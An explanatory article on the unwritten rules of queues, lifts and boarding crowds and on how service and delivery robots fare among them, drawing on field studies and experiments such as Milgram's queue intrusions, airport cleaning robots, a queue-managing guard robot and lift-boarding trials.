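# How service robots should behave in queues, lifts and boarding crowds

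## What rules do people follow in queues, at lifts and when boarding?

Service robots do useful work for people outside factories, such as cleaning floors, delivering meals or guiding visitors. They now move through airports, stations and office buildings, where they share doors, lifts and waiting areas with people. Signs and staff help a little, but people settle who goes first mainly by unwritten rules, which most would struggle to list.

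A delivery robot might be waiting for a lift in an office building when two office workers arrive, followed by a woman on crutches. When the doors open, two passengers want to get out, and there is room for about three of the four waiting. Without speaking, the people outside stand clear, let the passengers out, wave the woman on crutches in, and follow roughly in the order they arrived. It is much less clear what the robot should do, because it arrived first but its arrival may not count as taking a place in the queue.

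The person upstairs who ordered the lunch is the robot's customer. The three people at the lift are bystanders, who share the space with the robot without using it. A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and back up with approval or disapproval, whether or not any law requires it. The word covers both what people usually do and what they think one ought to do, which can differ. For example, commuters crowd the doors of a train, though many of them would agree that one ought to stand aside. A robot that simply copied the crowd would also copy behaviour that many people in it disapprove of.

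### How a queue works

The main rule is first come, first served, which engineers call FIFO ("first in, first out"). To follow it, a newcomer looks for the end of the line and stands there, which is easy only if the line has one end. *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) cites work by D. R. Gibson on how the layout of a place can make the order unclear. Where a line splits around an obstacle, a newcomer has more than one place to stand.

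People in long queues also follow rules about absence. Someone who steps away for a minute usually tells a neighbour and gets the place back, but someone who leaves for an hour without a word usually loses it. The psychologist Leon Mann studied an extreme case in August 1967, when about 10,000 people in 22 queues waited for the last chance to buy tickets at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. His assistants interviewed 216 of them between six and eight in the morning. The crowd had worked out a shift system in which one person could hold up to four places. According to results reproduced by Krawczyk and colleagues, 39% of those interviewed near the front (places 10 to 100) belonged to such a shift, yet only 25% of them considered place-keeping permissible. The two questions may not have covered exactly the same practice, but some people seem to have kept places even though they disapproved of it.

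Some other departures from the order of arrival cause little trouble. *The Psychology of Waiting Lines* (Maister, 1985), an essay for managers of service businesses, gives the example of a walk-in clinic that takes emergencies first. Shoppers also accept express checkouts for people with few items. Diners are less willing to accept a restaurant seating a later party first because its size fits the free table. This rule helps the restaurant, but the people still waiting have trouble seeing how it helps them.

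People can also claim priority, by asking to go first or just going first, out of the order of arrival. Yielding means letting someone else go first, even when one arrived earlier. People yield quite readily when a request comes with a reason. In Ellen Langer's 1978 photocopier experiment, which Krawczyk and colleagues also summarise, 60% of people agreed when a stranger asked to use the machine without giving a reason. Agreement rose to 94% when the stranger added "because I'm in a rush", and to 93% with "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. The favour was small, so the result is a poor guide to requests that would inconvenience the other person more.

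*A Market for Time* (Oberholzer-Gee, 2006) reports a field experiment in which a stranger offered randomly chosen people in queues up to $10 to let the stranger cut in. Most people agreed, and higher offers made them more likely to agree, but only a small minority took the money. Oberholzer-Gee attributes their reluctance to take the money partly to feeling obliged not to exploit a shortage. People plausibly took the offer as a sign of how badly the stranger needed to get ahead. If so, schemes in which a robot's operator buys it a place would be less likely to work.

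### What people do about queue-jumpers

Letting someone into a queue delays everybody further back, not only the person who lets them in. In the spring of 1978, the social psychologist Stanley Milgram had his graduate students study who objects when a stranger steps into a queue in New York. PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* gives the number of queues as 129 and describes the procedure. The intruder entered between the third and fourth person, said in a neutral tone "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here", and faced forward. The intruder left when someone told them off, or after a minute. In some trials two intruders came at once. In some, one or two accomplices already stood just behind the point of entry and did nothing. Milgram and his colleagues, who published the results in 1986, called these accomplices buffers.

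In about half of the lines, nobody reacted. Someone took physical action in 10% of them, ranging from a tap on the shoulder to a shove out of the line. People objected verbally in 21% and gave dirty looks or gestured in 15%. The table, based on figures in Krawczyk and colleagues, shows the share of trials in which the first person behind the intruders who was not in on the experiment objected.

| Buffers behind the intruders | One intruder | Two intruders |
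|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 86.9% |
| One | 16.7% | 20% |
| Two | 0% | 15% |

Milgram and his colleagues concluded that lost time alone could not explain who objected to an intruder, and that the shape of the line mattered too. Everyone behind an intruder loses about the same amount of time, but people closer to the intruder objected more often. With two intruders and no buffers, the person directly behind objected 87% of the time, the next person 44% and the one after that 9%. The person just ahead of the gap, who lost no time, still objected in 14% of all trials. Defending the queue seems to be the job of the person right behind the intruder, and if that person doesn't object, people further back mostly don't either.

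The jump from 36% to 87% calls for some caution, because part of the extra anger probably came from where the trials took place. *Milgram's Drawing Power of Crowds*, a reanalysis that draws on the students' original reports, shows that the conditions were spread unevenly across 17 locations. The students ran 18 of the 23 two-intruder trials at the rail ticket queue in Grand Central Terminal, where people had trains to catch. They ran 10 of the 22 single-intruder trials without buffers in more relaxed queues, such as those for stamps or snow cones.

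In a 1992 experiment, Bernd Schmitt and colleagues ran all 120 trials at the Grand Central ticket counter. In half of them, an accomplice simply pushed into the line. In the other half, the accomplice acted as a friend of someone already in it. *Milgram's Drawing Power of Crowds* reports that 48% of people reacted to the plain intruder and 12% to the supposed friend. The delay was the same in both cases, so people were mostly reacting to the lack of a visible excuse.

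The experiment also varied how many people stood behind the person under observation. Against a plain intruder, 37% reacted when nobody was behind them and 60% when two people were, which fits the idea that people defend the line as well as themselves. With thirty trials in each group, chance could account for part of that gap. The reanalysis turns the two figures into a formula for the probability of a reaction, where *m* is the number of people behind:

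P = 1 − exp(−0.456 × [1 + ln((*m* + 1.147) / 1.147)])

The calculation necessarily reproduces both figures, because it derives its two constants from those two data points. It predicts a reaction about 70% of the time when there are five people behind, a case the Grand Central experiment did not include.

Milgram had several explanations for why so many people kept quiet. People standing in single file and facing the same way find it hard to act as a group. Anyone who steps out to challenge an intruder may lose their place, and a fight would delay everybody. He also thought that absorbing intruders helps preserve the line, because they then have their own reason to want it orderly. *Cutting in Lines* (Allon, 2016) models queueing as a game in which no manager grants priority and each person decides whether to cut in and whether to let others do so. It derives conditions under which such behaviour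 can be stable. Calculation may not fully explain how people behave, though, because strangers in a queue will rarely meet again, yet many still keep to the rule while others do, and put up with some unpleasantness to rebuke a person who breaks it.

### Lifts, trains and boarding gates

At a lift or train, unlike at a ticket counter, people want to enter a space full of people who want to leave it, so the custom is to let others out first. This seems polite, but it also works better for the people boarding, because nobody can enter a full lift until someone has left. People keep clear of the doorway for the same reason. It also explains why a passenger at the front of a crowded lift can step out to let someone past and then get back in ahead of those waiting, without anyone regarding this as pushing in.

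Order of arrival matters less at lifts and when boarding than at a counter. When a lift has room for everyone, whoever stands nearest the doors tends to go in first, and the others hardly notice. Arrival order matters again when the lift cannot take everybody. On a crowded platform, people may never follow it. Maister describes people waiting for a subway train as more a mob than a queue, with each person staying nervous about whether they are keeping their place.

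At an airport gate, the operator sets most of the boarding order. Staff call passengers in groups, so arriving early helps a passenger only within their group. Priority passengers are people who may go first or get help under custom, an operator's rule or the law, for example because of disability, age, pregnancy or small children. They often board before the rest because they need more time or more space in the aisle, and in many countries operators must by law assist disabled passengers.

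Crowding at gates has a good deal to do with fear of missing out. Maister recalls an airline shuttle without assigned seats, whose passengers formed an agitated queue long before departure. An attendant told them the plane was big and they would all get on, and the mood in the lounge changed at once. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people follow boarding rules more calmly when they trust there is a place for them.

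### Why an unfair wait feels longer

Maister starts from the formula S = P − E, where S is satisfaction, P is what people perceive and E is what they expected. Neither P nor E is the measured waiting time. In his best-known example, guests at a hotel group complained about slow lifts. The hotels put up mirrors where people waited, and complaints fell substantially although the lifts ran no faster.

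Maister argues that unfair waits feel longer than fair ones because they make people anxious. People in an orderly line can stop thinking about the order and read a message. Once a later arrival has gone first, they have to keep watch, and time feels longer to people who are watching it. Being overtaken also upsets their estimate of the wait, which they base on the number of people ahead. It often happens without explanation, too, and Maister holds that unexplained waits feel longer than explained ones. Take-a-number systems deal with much of this by making the order visible, so that nobody has to guard it.

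Maister put these propositions forward for others to test, and his essay supports them mostly with observation and anecdote. Schmitt's research, as reported by Krawczyk and colleagues, offers some firmer support. It found that people accept a delay far more easily when the service provider causes it than when an intruder does. Bystanders might see a robot that holds up a lift either as part of the building, like a slow door, or as an intruder pushing in.

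### How the rules vary from place to place

New Yorkers seemed much more relaxed than people in Melbourne about keeping places for others. In Mann's Melbourne ticket queues, between 24% and 35% of the people interviewed thought this was acceptable, depending on how far back they stood. At Grand Central in New York, only about one person in eight reacted when a newcomer joined an apparent friend.

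The comparison is rough, because giving an interviewer an opinion is different from reacting on the spot. The stakes also differed. Krawczyk and colleagues describe a sale at the Melbourne ground with 12,500 tickets, 22 queues and a limit of four tickets a person, so tickets would run out at about the 142nd place in each queue. Letting someone in near the front could leave a person further back without a ticket. Of those interviewed in the first hundred places, 46% had observed hostility towards people pushing in, against 27% of those beyond the 210th place, who had less to lose. We cannot tell from these two studies how much of the contrast is due to the country and how much to the occasion. The New York trials suggest that the occasion matters a great deal, since tolerance may differ between a post office and a railway station in the same city.

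### What the rules assume about those who follow them

These customs developed among people and rely partly on body language that people show without trying. Milgram's intruders became part of the line by stepping into it and facing forward. A person waiting for a lift looks at the doors, shifts from foot to foot and moves up when the others do. When a box-shaped robot on wheels stands near the same doors, people may not be able to tell whether it is waiting, charging or broken. If it has no obvious front, it also cannot show that it is waiting by facing the doors.

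People in a queue are also visibly giving up time, which is much of what makes their claim to the next place understandable. A robot loses nothing by waiting, and the customer who does lose time is upstairs and out of sight. Maister describes a similar case between people, in which a receptionist answers the telephone while visitors stand at the desk. The visitors resent it because a distant caller has gone ahead of people who made the effort to come. A robot that takes the last space in a lift puts bystanders in much the same position. Milgram's idea about absorbed intruders also does not apply to robots, because a robot let into a line gains no interest in keeping it orderly.

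Shame also helps enforce queue rules. Most objections in the New York lines were words, looks and gestures, which work because people mind them. A robot doesn't respond to a glare unless someone has built it to detect and respond to glares, and the operator who might feel embarrassed is usually elsewhere. Any restraint in the robot's behaviour therefore has to come from decisions its makers and operators made beforehand. The robot also can't easily shame anyone else. A person who steps in front of it won't be confronted, except perhaps by bystanders, so the robot keeps its place largely because the people around it choose to let it.

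## What happens when robots work among queues and crowds?

Robots already work in stations and airports, mostly with staff close by or when few people are about. In a 2025 trial in Shenzhen, in southern China, delivery robots took the metro. China Daily's *Robot successfully navigates subway to deliver goods* (2025) reports that on 14 July a robot boarded a Line 2 train without help, carrying stock for the 7-Eleven shops inside the stations. The metro company runs the project with VX Logistics. According to EyeShenzhen (2025), a shop worker orders through an app, someone loads the goods, and the robot plans its own route to the shop.

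Accounts of the trial differ on its size. Popular Science's *Robots in China are riding the subway to make 7-Eleven deliveries* describes 41 robots getting on and off trains in service. China Daily describes one robot's journey and gives 41 as the number needed to supply every 7-Eleven on the network at peak hours. It is unclear whether 41 robots rode the metro or the company hoped to run that many. The project was still in testing.

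EyeShenzhen, Popular Science and Shenzhen Government Online all report that the robots travel outside the rush hour. This avoids most of the difficulty, because nobody much minds who boards a half-empty train first, but it doesn't settle what a robot should do on a packed platform. China Daily reports that the robots avoid pedestrians and board by themselves, but not whether they wait for passengers to get off.

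### Cleaning robots at an airport

Cleaning robots are more established among passengers. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two of them, one chest-high and one hip-high, at a major European airport where staff used them every day. A cleaner would drive the robot to its area by hand, set it going and then work alongside it, sweeping under benches and in other places the robot could not reach. The robots ran autonomously only while they cleaned. On one trip, staff took the larger robot in a lift under manual control, so they decided how it behaved there.

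The researchers recorded six hours of video, mostly with handheld cameras. They picked out 40 fragments, each ten seconds to three minutes long, in which something went wrong, went particularly smoothly, or seemed unusual or typical. They then selected 22 shorter clips from these fragments and transcribed them moment by moment. The method comes from conversation analysis, which examines how each person's action responds to the one before. Timing matters because a step to the side can mean something different if it comes a second later.

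In one scene, the smaller robot was sweeping in front of a closed gate, in nobody's way, when a plane arrived and passengers began to come through. The robot moved into the gate area and got stuck behind a luggage trolley. People had to walk round it until the cleaning supervisor drove it away. A human cleaner would probably have moved off when the first passengers appeared. The floor that arriving passengers need at an airport gate can be empty until a few seconds before they come out.

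In another scene, a couple and a mother with a child were walking towards a robot's path in an open hall. If the robot had kept going, it would probably have passed before they arrived. Instead it stopped directly in front of them, and both groups stopped too. Nobody moved for a few seconds. Then one group went round the robot to the left and the other to the right. The robot started again almost at once, into the path the mother and child had just chosen. The mother had to pull the child into a near-run to get past, and the robot turned slightly towards them as they went.

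Brown and colleagues use this scene to illustrate the *halting problem*, a term from earlier research on self-driving cars that is unrelated to the halting problem in computer science. When a robot stops, people nearby cannot tell whether it is yielding to them or has stopped for some other reason, so they do not know whether to wait or go. In the hall, the people eventually mistook the stop for a chance to go.

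Pedestrians usually resolve this by continuously adjusting to each other. When someone veers left, the others see where they are heading and make room. The mother signalled her path this way when she changed course, but the robot drove into the space she had picked. Clearer signals from the robot might have prevented the stand-off, as a later section explains. An engineer who counted only collisions would have scored the episode as a success, since the robot detected people, stopped and hit nobody.

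In the third scene, three people were queuing at a café counter, a man in front and two women behind him, when the robot turned towards the small gap between the man and the first woman. The man stepped forward and the women moved back to let it through. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side, and the woman nearest the gap moved again to widen it. After a pause, the robot's steering wheel spun all the way right and all the way left. The robot then drove round the far side of the queue, where the woman at the back also had to get out of its way.

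The people in the queue made room for the robot twice, but it used neither opening. It would have gained little by going through, because the gap led only to the counter. A passer-by would have seen at a glance that the three people were queueing and that the space between them was part of the line. Software can detect a queue from where people stand and which way they face, but the robot showed no sign of doing so.

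Queue detection would have helped less in front of the airport's toilets, where the researchers filmed eight people waiting or going in. Some were waiting for a companion rather than queuing. The robot went back and forth about a metre from the doors. It steered between a couple and their luggage, forcing them to snatch up their bags, then stopped in front of the entrance. Most travellers would recognise what these people were doing because they have waited outside a toilet with someone's suitcase themselves.

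These scenes don't show how often such trouble occurs. The researchers chose them to illustrate problems that designers of robot navigation had neglected. They note that the robots moved without difficulty much of the time, mostly avoided collisions and caused only short delays. They worked at a single airport, and their visible cameras may have drawn extra attention to the robots. The video is more useful for showing how a stand-off develops, because one clear case is enough to establish that a safety stop can cause a stand-off.

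### Who steps aside?

*Findings From A Qualitative Field Study with An Autonomous Robot in Public* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2022) describes how people reacted to a large commercial cleaning robot at a train station. According to Brown and colleagues' summary, the reactions included noticing the robot and moving out of its way. The qualitative study aimed to cover the range of people's behaviour, so it complements the hand-picked scenes from the airport.

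*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* describes how cleaning robots wait silently when something blocks their path. A silent, stationary robot creates the halting problem and leaves the person to work out what should happen next, even though waiting sounds considerate.

*Perceived Appropriateness* (Zhou, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, provides much firmer numbers. It reports 427 conflicts between pedestrians and a robot, meaning situations in which the two would collide unless at least one changed speed or direction. They took place at the Marineterrein, a former navy base near the centre of Amsterdam with offices, cafés, narrow pavements and more open areas. The robot was a low vehicle about a metre long that weighed 50 kilograms and travelled at one metre per second, roughly walking pace.

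This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself. The operator walked within about ten metres of the robot and tried not to look connected with it. The operator had instructions to steer round parked bicycles and other objects but to ignore people, neither slowing down nor turning for them. If a pedestrian came within 50 centimetres of the robot's front, the operator made an emergency stop. Two observers took turns driving the robot and recording what happened, for more than 30 hours over two weeks in summer 2022. They filled in forms instead of filming, to protect people's privacy.

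Pedestrians yielded in 414 of the 427 conflicts (97%), usually fairly early. The table shows how they yielded in the cases for which Zhou gives a breakdown. Many people changed both path and speed, so the last two columns overlap.

| Type of conflict | Share of all conflicts | Changed path | Changed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 69% | 249 of 277 | 68 of 277 |
| Person coming from behind | 17% | 56 of 66 | 34 of 66 |
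| Crossing paths | 14% | 36 of 51 | 41 of 51 |

People whose path crossed the robot's tended to yield later than people who met it head-on. They were also more likely to slow down or speed up, and some found a place to wait until it had passed. People on their own yielded earlier than pairs, and pairs earlier than larger groups. People who yielded later passed closer to the robot.

The most relevant result for queues is that five of the 14 conflicts with stationary pedestrians ended in an emergency stop. Making way takes more effort for someone standing still, who has to start moving, than for someone already walking, who can sidestep. People in a queue might be even more reluctant to move, for fear of losing their place. But 14 cases are too few to settle this, and at the airport café all three people in the line moved.

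Some pedestrians tested the robot. In about 9% of conflicts, people deliberately interacted with it, such as by stopping to film it, touching it, making a kicking motion or, in two cases, jumping over it. People deliberately blocked its way nine times. Three of these blockages led to an emergency stop, but in five the person gave up late and moved. The observers had the impression that people backed off because the robot did not react. A more responsive robot might therefore encourage more of this behaviour, at least while it is a novelty.

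The team also interviewed 60 people in 32 groups or alone, straight after they had met the robot. Most were positive and called it "strange", "interesting" or "nice". When asked whether the robot should change its behaviour, people became more critical, especially on narrow streets. It was hard to tell their opinion from how early they had yielded. People who felt strongly that the robot should adapt had yielded early or very early in nine of 12 encounters, and people who saw no need for it to adapt had done so in four of five. An operator who looked only at how smoothly people got out of the way would miss most of the dissatisfaction. Gaze and distance may be better clues, since people who wanted the robot to adapt looked at it for longer and left it less room.

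### How much of the adjusting do people do?

At the airport, at the station and in Amsterdam, bystanders moved to accommodate the robot. Researchers have seen the same with delivery robots on pavements. Brown and colleagues describe a study in Tallinn in which passers-by freed robots stuck in the snow. Together with the 97% figure from Amsterdam, these cases seem to show that people do nearly all the adjusting.

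That figure depends heavily on the design of the experiment. The operators were not supposed to give way, so every conflict had to end with the person moving or with an emergency stop. The result shows that people will nearly always step aside for a robot that refuses to, but not how they would divide the effort with a robot that tried to do its share. The operators found it hard to be so inconsiderate. All three times the robot met someone carrying big boxes, the operator yielded and noticed only afterwards that this broke the rules of the study.

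The airport robots were ordinary commercial machines with no such instruction, which makes them a fairer example. But the published scenes were chosen because they showed difficulties. Passengers presumably step round human cleaners too, and neither study compared the robots with a person pushing a cleaning machine through the same crowd, so nobody can say how much extra work the robots caused.

The airport video better supports a narrower claim, that the robots did not adjust in return. People in a crowd constantly move for each other and don't usually resent it, because the other person moves too. In the café queue, three people rearranged themselves and the robot did not respond. In the hall, the mother went round the robot and it drove towards her. In both cases, people did a little extra work, then more because their first effort failed.

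Staff had to adjust as well. The airport's cleaners took over by hand when a robot got too close to passengers, and they preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. They sometimes cleaned again where a robot had already been. During the fieldwork, someone phoned the manufacturer about a faulty machine. Even so, the robots saved the cleaners time, and the people involved considered them a success. Brown and colleagues conclude that the robots changed the cleaners' work more than they removed it, since looking after a robot had become part of the job.

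Whether any of this matters is debatable. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that public places cope well with disruption, and that people walk round a robot and carry on with their day. But they argue that small frustrations add up, and will do so faster as robots become more common. People also need free floor space to step aside. The mother and child had a whole hall in which to go round the robot, but at the doors of a full train they would have had nowhere to go. Good results from quiet hours and open spaces are therefore weak evidence of how a robot would perform there.

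### A robot that looks after the queue

Robots can also keep order in queues. *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at Kyoto University and the research institute ATR. In Japan, security guards often manage queues at public events, so the team began by interviewing three of them. The guards said they stand where trouble is likely, such as at the end of the line, at a bend, or where a road interrupts it. They lead newcomers to the end, make announcements, and correct people who fail to move up, block a passage or jump the queue. They try to be polite but firm and to give a reason, because visitors who feel ordered about may complain to the management.

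The team then hired another guard and four novices to act out the job, each receiving a newcomer 30 times. Three of the novices waited between one and a half and two metres from the last person in line, and all four just pointed newcomers to the end. The guard stood within a metre of the last person, almost as if he were queueing. When a newcomer approached, he looked at her and nodded, stepped out of his spot, told her this was the end of the queue, and moved to the new end behind her. The robot copied this routine, in effect holding the next place in the queue and giving it up to each person who came.

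Researchers dressed Robovie, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, in a guard's uniform and hat. For ten days in April and May 2022, it worked about two and a half hours a day at the entrance to a train ride at a children's event in Japan. It successfully directed 97% of the visitors who joined the queue (2,421 of 2,486). About one visitor in ten did not line up at the first request. These were often children who had stopped to look at the robot, and parents frequently had to explain the request to them.

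The robot could also correct people for leaving a gap of more than a metre and a half in the line, or for standing in the queueing area without joining the queue. A human operator in another room first had to confirm that the person was really at fault. The robot then approached the person, asked politely, and bowed if they complied. If they did not, it repeated the request up to three times in all before giving up.

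The robot asked for this confirmation 101 times. The operator rejected 39 as false alarms and approved 62. The researchers later excluded eight of the approved cases, mainly because the visitors had already corrected themselves or staff had influenced them. In 52 of the remaining 54, the visitors did as the robot asked. In the other two, they kept ignoring it and a member of staff stepped in. In one of these, a mother sat down on the floor with her two children near the end of the queue and kept talking to them through all of the robot's three requests.

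Of the 87 visitors the team interviewed, 60 had a positive impression of the robot, six had a negative one, and the rest were in between. Many of the positive comments were that it was cute, new or good for children, but about half of those who liked it also praised how it handled the queue. Of the 72 visitors who said whether they would prefer a robot or a human for the job, 23 chose the robot, 19 chose the human, and 30 had no clear preference. All four staff members said the choice depended on circumstances, such as the size of the event or how capable the robot was.

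Visitors also compared being corrected by a robot with being corrected by a person. Of the 73 whom the robot had not corrected, 43 thought a robot's correction would be easier to accept, often because it would carry no emotion. The team managed to interview only six people whom the robot had corrected. Two found it easier to accept than a person's correction, and two found it much the same. One said it would depend on mood, and one found it more uncomfortable because they could not guess what the robot would say next.

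The setting was favourable to the robot. Several parents told the interviewers that having small children beside them gave them a reason to set a good example. People who disliked the robot may have declined to talk, and the team did not hear from those who had ignored it. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to events for adults, or to countries where guards carry weapons and do less to help visitors.

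The robot ran by itself for 97% of its working time, but the operator still had to step in 265 times, or once every 5.8 minutes on average. Most of these interventions were brief, and more than half were to tell the robot which part of the floor the queue was now using. A second person stood nearby with an emergency stop control. Visitors in this trial had to adjust very little, partly because the robot was designed to move out of their way and partly because the operator was correcting it.

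### May a robot correct people who push in?

The guards said queue-jumping was one of the common problems they deal with, but the robot did not look for it. The trial still shows what a robot would need to detect it.

There is a fair case for letting a robot guard a queue. People in the New York queues often let intruders in, and anyone who objects risks a quarrel or losing their place. A robot has no place to lose and does not get upset. One of the event staff said that people take offence when another person corrects them, but that "you can't argue much with a robot". Another said that leaving corrections to the robot made the work less mentally taxing.

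However, most of the people the robot corrected had made an honest mistake. They had not noticed that the line had moved, or did not know where to stand, and were happy to correct it. Someone who pushes into a queue usually knows what they are doing. Edirisinghe and colleagues expect a robot to have much less effect on deliberate rule-breakers, and a robot that gives up after the third request has no other way to persuade them. The result of 52 out of 54 is therefore a poor guide to how queue-jumpers would respond.

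Recognising a queue-jumper is also harder than measuring a gap. Even with simple rules about distance, the robot was wrong nearly four in ten times when it suspected someone of pushing in. Whether someone is pushing in depends on what happened earlier and on who knows whom. A father rejoining his family after going to the toilet moves through the line much as an intruder does. People at Grand Central made allowances for apparent friends, so a robot that challenged everyone who entered in the middle would enforce a stricter rule than they did.

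A few visitors thought being corrected by a robot would be more embarrassing than being corrected by a person, partly because it would attract more attention. Edirisinghe and colleagues leave open whether the developer, the organisation using the robot or someone else should be responsible for the harm if it wrongly rebukes somebody. They think a human should make such judgements or at least supervise them.

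Whom the robot acts for also matters. The robot in the trial worked for the organiser, wore a uniform that showed this, and was not queuing for anything itself. The uniform may have helped, but the team did not test the robot without it. A delivery robot that told someone to go to the back would be defending its own customer's place, so bystanders would have good reason to doubt its fairness. On this evidence, it seems reasonable for a robot to correct a queue-jumper only if it acts for whoever runs the queue and a person has confirmed the queue-jumping.

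A robot may often not need to accuse anybody. The guards said some visitors walk into the middle of a line because they have mistaken where it ends. A robot can prevent that by standing at the end of the line and pointing it out, which is what the robot at the train ride did most of the time.

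## What do people accept when they and a robot want the same lift?

Researchers often use lifts to test whether people will let a robot go first, because there is little room inside, anyone at the doors can see who arrived first, and the outcome is clear within a minute. The question also matters in practice, because a delivery robot on wheels cannot take the stairs. To use a lift, a robot has to join a routine that people carry out without thinking. *Robots Waiting for the Elevator* (Racca, Willamowski and colleagues, 2025) describes taking the lift as a "non-event", in which people barely interact and show their intentions by where they stand.

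The experiments usually make the conflict between person and robot sharper than it would be on an ordinary day, because the experimenter says the lift has room for only one of them. In an office the two could often ride together, and people who object to losing a lift to a robot might not mind sharing one with it.

Robotics researcher AJung Moon and colleagues asked eight people to rank four things a robot might do in twelve versions of this situation, an early study that Moon describes in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). The robot could offer to take the next lift, stand there and do nothing, tell the person to get out, or explain that its errand was urgent and ask whether the person was in a hurry. When the robot carried urgent mail, participants preferred it to talk to the person and liked it least when it did nothing. When the mail was ordinary, they wanted the robot to give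 way. Eight people are far too few to establish a rule, but larger experiments have since tested what happens when a robot asks.

### When a delivery robot cuts in

In *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 30 participants, aged 27 on average, each meet a delivery robot three times at a lift on the ground floor. The robot, Neubie, was already in commercial use in South Korea. It is 69 centimetres tall and has a face with two eyes on its front. A researcher steered it by hand.

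The experimenter told participants that the lift's weight limit allowed only one person or one robot at a time, and to stand still while the robot was moving. Either the participant or the robot went to a marked spot in front of the doors, and the other then joined. The experimenter pressed the button, and the robot yielded, cut in or kept to the order of arrival. After each trial, participants rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7.

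| Robot's behaviour | Arrived first | Boarded first | Acceptance | Sociability | Speed of own wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting in | Person | Robot | 4.10 | 3.46 | 3.07 |
| Yielding | Robot | Person | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.94 |
| First come, first served | Person | Person | 5.31 | 5.00 | 5.51 |

Cutting in scored worse than both alternatives on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large. But an average of 4.10 is close to the middle of the scale, so people who had just lost their lift to a robot were lukewarm about it, and few can have been very angry.

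There was no significant difference between yielding and first come, first served, but the person boarded first in both conditions. Kim and colleagues say that bystanders did not require the robot to yield. However, the experiment left out the case in which the robot arrives first and boards first, as when a delivery robot is already waiting and two office workers walk up. The result shows that people like first come, first served when it favours them, but not whether they like it when it favours the robot.

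Participants whom the robot overtook gave speed a low rating of 3.07, which may partly reflect that they had not got into the lift. Each trial ended when the doors closed after the first boarding, so these participants were still on the landing. Kim and colleagues take the rating as support for the idea that unfair waits feel longer.

### What the customer notices

The same 30 people also played the customer. In an office, they ordered an item through a mock-up phone app and waited for the robot to bring it. For the last part of the journey, three versions of the app showed a 35-second video from the robot's viewpoint, in which the robot yielded, cut in or kept to the order of arrival at the lift. A fourth version showed only a progress display for the same 35 seconds. Meanwhile, a researcher put the item into the robot outside the office door, so that it seemed to have made the delivery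 by itself.

As customers, people rated the three behaviours similarly. Mean acceptance was 5.69 for cutting in, 5.59 for yielding and 5.79 for first come, first served, and the three did not differ significantly on any measure. Whether customers could see the robot mattered more. They rated the delivery as faster with any of the videos (5.26 to 5.74) than with the progress display (4.40). The progress display had the highest mean acceptance (6.23) but did worst on every other measure. None of the differences in acceptance between individual displays was significant, so its high score may be due to chance.

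Kim and colleagues measured the size of these effects with a statistic called partial eta squared:

η²ₚ = SS(condition) / (SS(condition) + SS(error))

SS stands for "sum of squares", a measure of variation. The formula divides the variation associated with the robot's behaviour or the display by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. For acceptance, the result was 0.31 among bystanders and 0.09 among customers. The customers' figure covers all four displays, so even this small effect may be due more to the progress display than to the robot's behaviour.

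The paper claims that bystanders and customers agree that robots should not cut in, but its ratings support this only for bystanders. Customers also did not have to choose between courtesy and speed, because a robot that cut in reached them no sooner than one that yielded. They might be glad that a robot cut in if their lunch arrived five minutes earlier as a result.

Participants charted how their mood as customers changed over the course of a delivery, and 49 of the 90 charts dipped while the robot was on its way. In their notes, they mentioned the wait and doubts about whether the robot could find its way through a complicated building. An operator would probably please customers more by showing them where the robot is than by having it push ahead at the lift.

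### Asking to go first

*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) tested requests made by a robot, which Kim's experiment did not include. In the online experiment, 335 people, 93% of whom had no experience with robots, watched videos filmed from the viewpoint of a high-rise resident who is carrying heavy shopping and is short of time. The resident calls a small lift, and then a computer-generated humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall arrives with a food delivery.

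Participants chose between letting the robot go first and taking the lift themselves. If the robot went first, they had to wait 30 seconds while the lift travelled up. They had seen both outcomes in two practice rounds, so they knew about the wait before they chose.

Before each encounter, participants read a short text meant to shape their expectations of the robot, a technique psychologists call priming. Some read that the robot would give priority to humans and that its makers had programmed it to be submissive. Others read that it would not always give priority and that it was programmed to be dominant. People who had read the first text put the chance of the robot going first at 30% on average, compared with 75% for those who had read the second.

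The robot said nothing in the first round. In the second, it made either an appeal ("Would you please let me go first?") or a command ("Let me go first!"). It gave the same reason for both, that it urgently had to deliver the food before it got cold. After participants chose, the robot either waited or went in, regardless of their choice. The researchers excluded the combination in which a robot described as dominant waits, leaving six groups of 52 to 59 people.

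| What people expected | Request in second round | What the robot did | Would give way, no request | Would give way, after request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | Appeal | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| Robot waits | Appeal | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| Robot goes first | Appeal | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| Robot waits | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
| Robot waits | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |
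| Robot goes first | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |

A little over a third of people were willing to give way when the robot made no request. Willingness rose in every group once the robot asked, and the rise was statistically significant in all but one group, where willingness went from 34% to 50%. Everybody met the silent robot first, so some of the increase could come from having been through the situation before.

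The most striking figure is 83%, and Babel and colleagues use it to suggest that people's expectations may need to change for service robots to work efficiently. It is significantly higher than the results in three of the other groups, but not significantly higher than the 68% or the 65%. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence of how much the expectation helped once the robot had asked politely, or how much politeness helped once people expected the robot to go first.

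People in the 83% group had also already watched the robot go in ahead of them in the silent round. Some may have given way because they assumed it would go in anyway, rather than because they thought it should. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the group found the robot more acceptable, polite and trustworthy when it asked than when it went in without speaking.

People liked the appeal better than the command, though it was less clear that the appeal worked better. More people gave way after the appeal in all three comparisons, by 18, 18 and 6 percentage points, but none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The command also made people more resentful, so an operator would have little reason to use one.

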